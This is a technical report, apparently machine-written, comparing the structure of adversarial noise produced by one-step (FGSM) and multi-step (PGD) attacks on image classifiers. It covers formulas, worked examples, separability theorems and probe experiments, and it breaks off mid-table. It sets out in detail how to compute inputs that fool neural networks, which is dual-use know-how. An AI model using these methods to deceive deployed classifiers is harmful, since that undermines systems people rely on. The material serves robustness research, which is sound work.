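# One-step and multi-step adversarial noise in image classifiers: how their structure differs

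## How one-step and multi-step attacks make their noise

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Anyone with access to the network's internals can compute a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network give the wrong label. The adversarial noise is the attacked image minus the original. Some attacks compute this noise in a single step, while others take many small steps, recalculating the direction of the change at each one. This report compares the structure of the noise that the two kinds of attack produce.

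Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the one direct test, comparing 5, 10 and 100 steps, in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*. They found that the number of steps hardly changed how well a linear classifier could sort noise by the label of the image it was made for. One-step and multi-step noise can still differ in shape, direction and strength.

### The gradient with respect to the image

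An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. Most of the research here uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so they write limits on the noise as fractions such as 8/255.

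A network with weights θ turns the image x into a probability for each class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how poorly those probabilities fit the true label y. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. One backward pass through the network computes them all.

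### One step: FGSM

The attacker works under a budget ε, the most that any input value may change. Within it, the aim is to raise the loss as far as possible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this problem easy by replacing the loss with its first-order approximation around the original image. Writing g for the gradient and δ for the noise:

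L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each input value contributes its own term to the sum, so the best choice is to push every value to its limit, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each slope but discards its size, so a value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope. Under the approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and that sum tends to grow with the number of input values. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, invisible changes can do so much damage because thousands of them add up.

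For a linear model such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst noise within the size limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. FGSM noise with ε = 0.25 (on the 0-to-1 scale) raised the error rate to 99%. But a deep network's loss curves, so the slope measured at the original image may be wrong a short distance away.

### Many steps: PGD

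The natural fix is to take a shorter step, measure the slopes again and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this under the name "basic iterative method". Each step moved every value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and for ε = 8 their rule gives ten steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised the version now in general use, projected gradient descent or PGD:

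δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)))

α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the noise back to the nearest point inside the budget. When the budget limits each value separately, projection is clipping. For example, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a noise value of +10 becomes +8. Implementations also clip the attacked image to keep its values in the valid range. The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. PGD-10 means PGD with ten steps.

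The step size and the number of steps together determine how much of the budget an attack can use. Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 for a budget of 8, a total travel of 14. *The Shape of Events* (2026), a paper on image recognition from edges, describes α = 2.5·ε/K for K steps as conventional. Total travel is then two and a half times the budget, so projection may have to bring the noise back within the limit. With ten steps and ε = 8/255, the step size is 2/255. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, includes a weak probe, PGD-3, which takes three steps of 2/255. If it starts at the original image, its noise cannot exceed 6/255, which is below an 8/255 limit.

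PGD usually starts from a point drawn uniformly at random from inside the budget. An attacker can also use several restarts, each from a new random point, and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but the end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90° to one another. Two PGD runs on the same image can thus produce about equally damaging noise in nearly unrelated directions. Low agreement between FGSM and PGD noise therefore means little until someone has measured the agreement between separate PGD runs.

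A one-step attack can also have a random start. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) draw a random starting point, take one gradient-sign step and clip the result. They point out that a step of size ε from such a point may not end at the limit. With ε = 8, a noise value that starts at −5 and moves up by 8 ends at +3.

### One pixel value through both attacks

For example, an input value might be 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ε = 8 and a step size of 2 (8/255 and 2/255 on the rescaled images). If its slope at the original image is positive, FGSM adds 8 and stops at 128.

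PGD-10, started from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple, might go like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the slope | + | + | + | − | − | + | + | + | + | − |
| Noise after the step | +2 | +4 | +6 | +4 | +2 | +4 | +6 | +8 | +8 | +6 |

At step 9 the noise would have been +10, but projection cut it to +8. The final value is 126. The slope changed sign during the attack because it depends on the whole image, and the other 3,071 values were changing too.

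If the slope had stayed positive, PGD would have reached +8 at the fourth step and stayed there, matching FGSM. So without a random start, and with enough steps to reach the limit, the two attacks can differ only where slopes change sign within the budget. How often that happens depends on local linearity, meaning how closely the loss follows its first-order approximation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to produce a result close to PGD's.

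The example also shows, without an experiment, that the two kinds of noise differ in shape. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by +8 or −8. The exceptions are pixel values where the slope is exactly zero and those so near 0 or 255 that clipping reduces the change. PGD can also change pixel values by amounts in between. FGSM noise is therefore nearly as large as the budget permits, and PGD noise is about the same size or smaller.

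The smaller noise from a multi-step attack can still fool a classifier more often. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, with the same noise budget for each attack.

### Standard and adversarial training

The noise depends on the network as much as on the attack, so it helps to know how the network was trained. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss on unmodified images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attack:

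minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice the training program attacks each batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights on the result. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for this, giving equal weight to clean and attacked images. Adversarial training reduced their handwritten-digit network's error rate on FGSM-attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD.

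PGD takes more computation than FGSM because every step needs its own gradient. Wong and colleagues estimate that adversarial training with N steps takes roughly N times as much computation as standard training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods and reported 6,954 seconds for PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 1,996 seconds for FGSM training. FGSM training is faster but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks while remaining highly robust to the one-step attack.

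On CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao test ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, against PGD at 10, 20 and 50 steps and against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Zhang and colleagues also work mainly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Using the same network and dataset makes results easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from small images and one network design.

### Three meanings of "structure"

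Papers that find structure in adversarial noise may be measuring quite different things.

Class separability is how well a linear classifier, called a linear probe, can predict an image's label from only the noise made for that image. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, Zhang and colleagues call a set of noises linearly separable if some fixed direction v has a positive inner product with every noise multiplied by its label. For ten classes, the probe's accuracy measures how separable the noises are.

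In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained a network to identify the attack and its budget from the noise, which it did almost without error. They noted that this wasn't guaranteed to be possible, since very different algorithms might produce similar noise. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) also reports that attacks leave distinct patterns.

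The remaining meaning of structure is geometry, which covers the noise's size, direction and spatial frequency (how rapidly it varies from one pixel to the next). Direction is usually compared by the cosine of the angle between two noises, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Pan measured a cosine of 0.82 between the one-step training attack and PGD-10 in a healthy network, and 0.00 after catastrophic overfitting. For frequency, *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) reports that FGSM raised a measure of fine detail more than PGD did in a test on a single photograph.

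Two attacks can both produce noise that is easy to sort by class, even if their noise points in quite different directions. In a toy example, images have two input values and belong to one of two classes, cats and dogs. FGSM noise is (+8, +8) for every cat and (−8, +8) for every dog, while PGD noise is (+5, −3) for cats and (−5, −3) for dogs. The sign of the first number gives the class in both sets, so a linear probe can sort each set perfectly by class. The sign of the second number always gives the attack. For a cat, the cosine between the two noises is only about 0.24.

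If the PGD noise were instead (−5, −3) for cats and (+5, −3) for dogs, each set would still be perfectly separable by class, but a probe trained on FGSM noise that uses the first number would get every PGD noise wrong. So two kinds of noise can give equal probe accuracy while carrying the label in different ways. They can also be easy to tell apart when they point in the same direction. If PGD noise were FGSM noise shrunk by a quarter, the cosine between them would be 1, and size alone would identify the attack.

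### The same name for different attacks

Readers who compare papers should check the formula as well as the name. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of the linear-separability paper, call their one-step method FGSM. The 2023 version calls it "single-step PGD". The equation is the same in both, and it has no sign function:

x′ = x + η · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

This attack is reasonable under a different budget, which limits the Euclidean length of the noise instead of the change to each value, because the raw gradient is then the best direction for a linearised loss. But the theorems in both versions concern this raw-gradient noise and do not cover FGSM as defined above. Zhang and colleagues explain that the proof relies on the noise having Gaussian properties, which taking the sign would destroy.

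The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls the raw-gradient method Fast Gradient Value, but names are not always used consistently. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library of attacks, gives the formula for the "fast gradient sign method" without the sign function.

Multi-step attacks also have several names. Mądry and colleagues write FGSMᵏ for the multi-step variant of FGSM and treat it as essentially PGD. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) uses "PGD" only for the basic iterative method with a random start, whereas Wong and colleagues allow PGD to start from zero. In work on fast training, FGSM-RS means FGSM with a random start, and the suffix AT, as in PGD-AT, marks a training method that uses the attack.

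Even ε doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ε for the step size and ξ for the budget.

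## What theory predicts about the two kinds of noise

There are firm theoretical results for two cases. When the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, one-step and multi-step attacks raise it by nearly the same amount. When a network's weights are random or nearly random, a linear classifier can sort one-step noise by class. A fully trained network may fit neither case, but the two results help explain when the attacks should agree and when they may differ.

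### When the loss is linear

FGSM finds the noise of the permitted size that most increases a linear approximation of the loss. It is therefore guaranteed to find the best noise if the loss is linear within the budget, as *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) states.

Since no slope changes sign, PGD ends at the same noise as FGSM if it can move each value far enough. From the original image this takes ε/α steps, rounded up. From a random start, a value may have to cross the whole range from −ε to +ε, which takes up to 2ε/α steps. PGD-10 with ε = 8 and α = 2 can move a value by 20, which is always enough. The seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used can move it by only 14, so a value that starts below −6 and should end at +8 doesn't reach it. This happens to about one value in eight. The two methods also differ where the slope is exactly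 zero, because FGSM adds no noise there and PGD keeps the noise from the random start.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) derives the best noise for a linear loss under several kinds of budget. When the budget limits Euclidean length, the best noise is the rescaled gradient. One long step and many short ones from the original image also end in the same place under this limit, so the agreement doesn't depend on the sign function.

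### How far one step can fall short

Real losses curve. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the departure from linearity with one number per image, γ. It is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the actual loss and its first-order approximation:

γ = maximum over δ within the budget of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |

Here g·δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. Qin and colleagues use γ to show that noise δ can change the loss by at most |g·δ| + γ. Using the definition twice also limits the gap between FGSM and the best possible attack. With δF for the FGSM noise and δ* for the best noise:

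L(x + δ*) ≤ L(x) + g·δ* + γ

L(x) + g·δ* + γ ≤ L(x) + g·δF + γ

L(x) + g·δF + γ ≤ L(x + δF) + 2γ

The middle line holds because FGSM makes g·δ as large as the budget permits. The other two follow from the definition of γ. So FGSM's loss is at most 2γ below the highest possible loss, and PGD's loss can exceed FGSM's by at most 2γ.

How useful this guarantee is depends on the network. Qin and colleagues found γ to be of the order of 0.1 in CIFAR-10 networks trained with four or more PGD steps, which gives a tight bound of about 0.2. In networks trained with one or two steps, γ was of the order of 10. The resulting bound of about 20 is nearly useless, because a loss of 2.3 already means the true class has a probability of only 0.1.

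The bound applies to the loss and constrains the direction of the noise much less. Suppose PGD raises the loss at least as much as FGSM does. Each value that PGD moves to the opposite limit from FGSM reduces the gain predicted by the linear approximation by 2ε|gᵢ|, and the total reduction can't exceed 2γ. The absolute slopes of all the reversed values therefore add up to at most γ/ε. If γ is small, the attacks must agree where the slopes are steep. Where the slopes are almost flat, the noise can point either way with little effect on the loss, but the sign function gives those values as much weight as any others. So two noises can raise the loss by almost the same amount and still have a low cosine.

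### A two-variable example

Take an "image" with two input values, a and b, both zero at the start. The budget lets each move by up to 1, so the noise can be any point on the square from −1 to 1, and the loss is

L = a + b − 3ab

The loss has slope 1 − 3b in a and 1 − 3a in b. Both slopes are 1 at the origin, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2 there, but the actual loss is −1. This is below the starting loss of 0, so the attack has improved the classifier's answer.

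PGD with a step size of 0.25, started from (0.1, 0), goes like this:

| Step | Slope for a | Slope for b | Noise after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.70 | (0.35, 0.25) | 0.34 |
| 2 | +0.25 | −0.05 | (0.60, 0.00) | 0.60 |
| 3 | +1.00 | −0.80 | (0.85, −0.25) | 1.24 |
| 4 | +1.75 | −1.55 | (1.00, −0.50) | 2.00 |
| 5 | +2.50 | −2.00 | (1.00, −0.75) | 2.50 |
| 6 | +3.25 | −2.00 | (1.00, −1.00) | 3.00 |

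The loss of 3 is the highest on the square. PGD starts in the same direction as FGSM, but by the second step the slope for b is negative, so b decreases from then on. PGD's final noise, (1, −1), is perpendicular to FGSM's, (1, 1).

The mirrored start, (0, 0.1), leads to (−1, 1), where the loss is also 3. These two PGD noises point in opposite directions, so they are less similar to each other than either is to the FGSM noise.

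The loss differs from its linear approximation by −3ab, which has its largest magnitude at the corners, so γ = 3 and the bound is 6. The actual gap between FGSM and the best attack is 3 − (−1) = 4.

Without a random start, PGD fails here. Starting from the origin, the loss always has the same slope in both values, so the noise alternates endlessly between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). After ten steps it is at (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.25 and the same direction as the FGSM noise. This is a known weakness of sign steps, which stay the same size however small the slope becomes. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as ordinary projected gradient ascent with a step size that depends on the current gradient, and notes that such a rule can fail to converge even on convex problems.

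### How curvature turns the noise

PGD leaves FGSM's path when the gradient turns. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, relate the turn after one step to the curvature of the loss. They take the cosine between the gradient before the step and the gradient after it. For a small step of size α in direction v, their lemma gives

1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv/‖g‖

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient. Doubling the step roughly quadruples the misalignment. Curvature that only changes the gradient's length has no effect in this formula, because it doesn't turn the gradient.

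The approximation can fail badly over a full-sized step. In the two-variable example, a step along the diagonal changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (1 − 3α, 1 − 3α). The formula gives a misalignment of zero, which is correct while α is below 1/3. At α = 1, the end of the FGSM step, the gradient is (−2, −2) and its cosine with the original gradient is −1.

For exact results about many steps, the best source concerns a different attack. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, study the Frank–Wolfe attack, which at each step takes a weighted average of the noise so far and the full FGSM noise computed at the current point. After K steps the noise is a weighted average of K sign patterns, all of full size. If d is the number of input values, the longest noise the budget permits has Euclidean length ε√d, and their theorem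 gives the attack's length as a share of it:

‖δ‖ / (ε√d) = √(1 − 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ(1 − cos βᵢⱼ))

The sum runs over all pairs of steps, w is the weight of each step, and βᵢⱼ is the angle between the sign patterns at steps i and j. Each change of sign in a slope shortens the noise. If no slope changes sign, every cosine is 1, the noise has the greatest possible length, and the attack is the same as FGSM.

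With two equally weighted steps, a value whose slope flips gets +ε from one step and −ε from the other, which average to zero. If the slope flips for 30% of values, the noise has √0.7, or 84%, of its maximum length, and its cosine with FGSM noise is also 0.84. If it flips for 10%, both figures are 0.95. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts saw more than 30% flip in networks with catastrophic overfitting and as few as 10% in more robust ones.

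They also prove that long multi-step noise must be close to one-step (FGSM) noise. If K-step noise is at least √(1 − η) times the maximum length, its distance from one-step noise is at most √((K − 1)η) times that maximum. The bound is exact for two equally weighted steps but weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. For ten-step noise with 95% of the maximum length, it guarantees a cosine similarity with one-step noise of only about 0.54.

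None of this carries over directly to PGD, which adds steps and clips them. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts point out that a large enough step size pushes PGD noise to full length regardless of the gradients. In the two-variable example, the PGD noise (1, −1) is as long as the budget permits, even though one slope changed sign along the way. Long PGD noise therefore isn't evidence that the slopes kept their signs, although short PGD noise may be evidence that they changed.

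A random start shortens one-step noise for an unrelated reason. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that FGSM with a uniform random start and step size α has an average length of at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At α = 1.25ε, the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, FGSM noise with a random start is 0.89 times as long as plain FGSM noise. With a budget of 8, it is about as long as plain FGSM noise with a budget of 7. The error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the noise's length, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps one-step training mainly by shortening the noise.

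### Multi-step attacks as power iteration

The attacks can also differ when the network is linear within the budget, because the loss may still be a curved function of the network's outputs. Roth and colleagues analyse this case using the Jacobian J, a matrix of how fast each output score changes with each input value. To compute a gradient, the attack runs the image through the network and finds the direction u in which changing the scores would raise the loss most. The backward pass then multiplies u by Jᵀ to get a direction in which to change the image.

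This resembles power iteration, which finds the input direction that a matrix stretches most, its dominant right singular vector. The method multiplies a starting vector by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales the result and repeats. For example, if J doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, each round multiplies the first coordinate by 4 relative to the second. From (0.1, 1), the direction becomes (0.4, 1), then (1.6, 1), then (6.4, 1). Its cosine with the first axis, the direction J stretches most, rises from 0.10 to 0.37, 0.85 and 0.99, so the vector is still closer to the second axis after one round but nearly aligned with the first after three.

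Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training with PGD is equivalent to penalising the greatest stretch of J, under strict conditions. The budget must be small enough for every attacked image to stay in a region where the network is exactly linear. The step size must be infinite, so that each step overwrites the noise from the one before. The attack must also maximise the size of the change in the output scores instead of the usual cross-entropy loss. On this view, a one-step attack is a single round of power iteration, which in general doesn't get close to the dominant singular vector. They say this is why training on one-step noise protects poorly against multi-step attacks.

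With cross-entropy loss and more than two classes, one-step and multi-step noise can differ even if the network is linear within the budget. The gradient with respect to the output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the rest). With two classes, this gradient always points along the same line, so every PGD step has the same direction if the network is linear within the budget. With ten classes, the gradient weights the wrong classes by their current probabilities. Those can shift during the attack, for instance from "cat" towards "deer", and change the direction of the noise.

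Some evidence from trained networks fits the theory. Roth and colleagues attacked a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ten iterations. Under both standard and adversarial training, the noise aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors of the Jacobian and less with lower-ranked ones. It showed no such alignment with the singular vectors of a random network, used for comparison. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, built attacks aimed at chosen classes out of right singular vectors, adjusting the mixture at each step.

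### Why one-step noise can reveal the class

The results so far compare different noises for the same image. Class separability depends on what the noises for different images have in common, and the theory of these shared features covers only networks at or near their random starting weights.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single gradient step usually changes the sign of such a network's output. The noise has a length of about 1, while the image has a length of √d, which is about 55 for an image of CIFAR-10's size. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extends the result to a wider range of networks. Both papers consider one image at a time.

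Zhang and colleagues instead ask what the noises look like together. Their network has d input values and one layer of m hidden units:

f(x) = aᵀσ(Wx)

W is an m-by-d matrix of weights, and a is now a list of m output weights. The function σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero, with variance 1/d in W and 1/m in a. The label y is +1 or −1, and each image has length √d. The gradient of the output with respect to the image is

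∇f(x) = WᵀDa

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit that the image activates and a 0 for every other unit. The one-step noise, which here is the raw gradient of the loss, is WᵀDa multiplied by −y and by a positive number.

Only D changes from image to image. If an image activated every unit, its gradient would be Wᵀa. A typical image activates about half of the units, so its gradient is the sum of about half the terms in Wᵀa, one for each active unit. The noise points along this gradient or against it, depending on the label. This suggests v = −Wᵀa as the direction for a linear classifier. The inner product of v with a noise, multiplied by the label, is a positive number times aᵀWWᵀDa. If aᵀWWᵀDa is positive for every image, v classifies all the noises correctly.

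To see why it should be positive, Zhang and colleagues first treat D as the result of independent coin flips, unrelated to the weights. On average WWᵀ is the identity matrix, so the expected value is the expected sum of the squared output weights over the active units, which is 1/2. They give the variance as

5/(4m) + 1/d + 2/(md)

For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and m = 4,096, this is about 0.00063, a standard deviation of 0.025. Zero is then about 20 standard deviations below the mean. (Working through the expectation exactly gives 5/(4m) + 3/(4d) + 9/(4md) and a standard deviation of 0.023, which changes nothing below.)

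The gradients of different images overlap substantially. The shared vector Wᵀa has a length of about 1 and each image's gradient has a length of about 0.71, so the cosine between the shared vector and each gradient is about 0.71. Two images with unrelated activation patterns have gradients with a cosine of about 0.5, whereas the cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

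### From one image to 50,000

The margin is twenty standard deviations, but v must work for every image in the dataset at once. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and the variance, bounds the chance of failure for one image by 0.00063 divided by (1/2)², or about 0.0025. The union bound adds these bounds over all images, which gives about 126 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. To bring it below 1% with the same ratio of m to d, each image would need nearly 39 million input values.

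The trouble is that Chebyshev's inequality allows for distributions with far heavier tails than this one has. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a bound that falls exponentially. Their Theorem 3.1 states that v = −Wᵀa separates all n noises with probability at least

1 − 3Cn(e^(−c₁d) + e^(−c₂m))

for some constants C, c₁ and c₂. The number of images now only multiplies a quantity that shrinks exponentially as the image and the network grow.

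The proof splits aᵀWWᵀDa into two parts. The first is the squared length ‖WᵀDa‖², which is very likely above 1/16. The second is a sum of products of active units' weights with inactive units' weights. The two sets of weights are independent, so the products tend to cancel, and their sum is very likely within 1/32 of zero. When both bounds hold, the total is at least 1/32.

In a real network, W determines which units an image activates, so the activation pattern D is not independent of W, as coin flips would be. But D depends on W only through Wx, the action of W along the single direction x. Zhang and colleagues use a conditioning lemma from Montanari and Wu to separate that direction from the other d − 1, where W behaves like a fresh random matrix independent of D. The piece they separate off is very likely smaller than 1/64.

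The theorem applies to large d and m, and CIFAR-10's images are slightly too small for it to give a strong guarantee. One term in the proof's bound on the chance of failure is n·e^(−d/256), where n is the number of images and d is the number of values per image. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, this term alone allows a failure chance of about 30%. Doubling the number of values per image would reduce it to about two in a million, but would only halve the Chebyshev total. The true chance of failure at CIFAR-10's size is probably far smaller than the proof's bound.

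Zhang and colleagues also consider the attacked images, which are the original images plus noise. A linear classifier can separate these too if the number of input values per image, d, is much larger than the number of images, n, because it can then use a direction perpendicular to all the original images and respond only to the noise. CIFAR-10 has far more images than input values per image, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

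### Networks trained close to their starting weights

In the neural tangent kernel regime, very wide networks can fit their training data while their weights hardly change. Theorem 3.6 of Zhang and colleagues extends the result to these networks. It assumes that training changes W by at most 1/√m in spectral norm and a by at most 1/√m in Euclidean norm. The separating vector is still −Wᵀa, computed from the weights before training.

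In the proof, each trained quantity is its starting value plus a small change. Multiplying out these sums gives a main term, the one from Theorem 3.1, which is above 1/32. The change in W contributes at most a constant times 1/√m, and the change in a contributes at most a constant times 1/√d. Some hidden units also switch on or off during training, which contributes up to 1/log m.

That last quantity shrinks very slowly as m grows. It is 0.12 at m = 4,096, nearly four times the main term's guaranteed 1/32, and it falls below 1/32 only when m passes about 80 trillion. Theorem 3.6 therefore explains why a little training need not destroy separability, but it gives no guarantee for networks of practical size.

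### Beyond the theorems

Like FGSM, PGD and fully trained networks lie outside both theorems.

The sign step may be more of an obstacle to the proof than to separability. In the coin-flip version of the problem, each input value supplies one entry of WᵀDa and one entry of Wᵀa, and the two have a correlation of about 0.71. If the entry of WᵀDa is replaced by its sign, the product of the two is still positive on average. Over 3,072 independent pairs, these products sum to about 31 with a standard deviation of about 0.8, an even larger margin than the raw gradient gives. The calculation leaves out the dependence of D on W, so it makes the extension to FGSM plausible but does not prove it.

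A similar heuristic applies to multi-step attacks. At each step, the attack recomputes the gradient at a new point with a slightly different activation pattern. Each gradient should still be a partial copy of Wᵀa, and in a two-class problem the label gives every copy the same sign. The shared component would then add up over the steps, and the final noise would remain separable. Projection onto a Euclidean budget only shortens the noise, so it wouldn't change this result. The argument has a gap because Theorem 3.1 holds for images fixed independently of the weights, whereas PGD uses the weights to choose each point it visits and might reach the unusual points where the inner product is negative.

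Images do share some directions in which trained networks are vulnerable. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed singular vectors of the Jacobians of hidden layers, using only 64 images. A single resulting noise pattern could fool a network on more than 60% of 50,000 images. But because the same pattern works on images of many classes, a linear probe cannot use it to predict the label.

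Strong curvature can make the heuristic fail completely. Suppose images in one class have the loss a + b − 3ab from the two-variable example, and images in a second class have the loss −a − b − 3ab. FGSM noise is (1, 1) for every image in the first class and (−1, −1) for every image in the second, so a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly. PGD noise for the first class ends at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on the start. For the second class, PGD reaches the same two points from starts at (0, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0). If both starts are equally common in each class, no classifier, linear or not, can predict the class from the PGD noise better than chance.

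## Linear classifiers trained on the noise: does the number of steps change class separability?

The theorems don't cover PGD or fully trained networks, so those cases need experiments. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct one, comparing 5, 10 and 100 PGD steps, but they left out one-step noise and reported accuracy only on the noise used to train the classifiers.

### How the probe works

The network under attack was usually a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues saved a copy of the network every ten epochs and computed noise against each copy. They flattened the noise for each image into a list of 3,072 numbers and gave it the image's label. Then they fitted a linear model to the labelled noise with 50 steps of L-BFGS, a standard optimiser.

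The linear model has a list of 3,072 weights for each of the ten classes. It scores each class by taking the inner product of that class's weights with the noise, then predicts the class with the highest score. Training accuracy is the share of noises it classifies correctly among those used to fit it, and test accuracy is the same share for noise made from new images. Even for a new image, the attacker needs the true label to compute the noise, so the linear model recovers information that the attacker put in.

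Linear models fit the images themselves poorly. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured a training accuracy of 49.9% on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, using the same optimiser and number of steps.

### One-step noise

Zhang and colleagues first tested small two-layer convolutional networks, a setup close to the conditions of their theorems. The networks had widths from 4 to 256 and classified only about 80% of the images correctly. A linear model could classify the one-step noise from these networks almost perfectly at every width and throughout training, even though the proofs require very wide networks.

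For ResNet-18 they used a learning rate of 0.001, which they hoped was small enough to keep the weights near their starting values. The network's accuracy on its training images rose to 100%, and a linear model fitted the noise from every saved copy of the network perfectly. The linear model also did well on noise from test images, so the noise for different images shares directions that depend on the class. VGG11 and a wide ResNet gave similar results.

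These results may not all concern FGSM. The paper's formula for the one-step attack has no sign function, but the runs on VGG11 and the wide ResNet limited each value to 8/255, which suggests that those attacks did use one. If so, the classes remain separable even after the sign step, which the proofs couldn't cover.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the true one. The target was always the next class in the list. The probe had to predict the target, and it did about as well as before. But this rule pairs each true class with exactly one target, so the target labels are the true labels under new names. The result therefore can't show whether the noise contains features of the target class or of the true class.

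At a more common learning rate of 0.1, the noise became less linearly separable as training went on. A linear model still fitted the noise better than it fitted the images, and a two-layer network fitted the noise perfectly. The noise therefore still contained the label, but a linear model could no longer fully recover it.

### Why a confident network gives less separable noise

Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons for the decline. One is that the weights move far from their random starting values. The other is a change in the error at the network's last layer, the predicted probabilities p minus the correct answer e, which the backward pass turns into the gradient for the image:

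∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − e)

An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of roughly 0.1. The error is then about −0.9 for the true class and +0.1 for each of the others, so it is nearly the same for all images of one class but differs between classes.

A trained network is confident, and its small remaining doubt differs from image to image. Suppose it gives one cat photograph a score of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for everything else. A second cat photograph looks slightly like a deer, and gets 8 for cat, 4 for deer and 0 for the rest. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and a temperature T divides the scores first, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The errors for the first photograph are:

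| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | −0.021 | +0.018 | +0.0003 |
| T = 10 | −0.81 | +0.13 | +0.09 |

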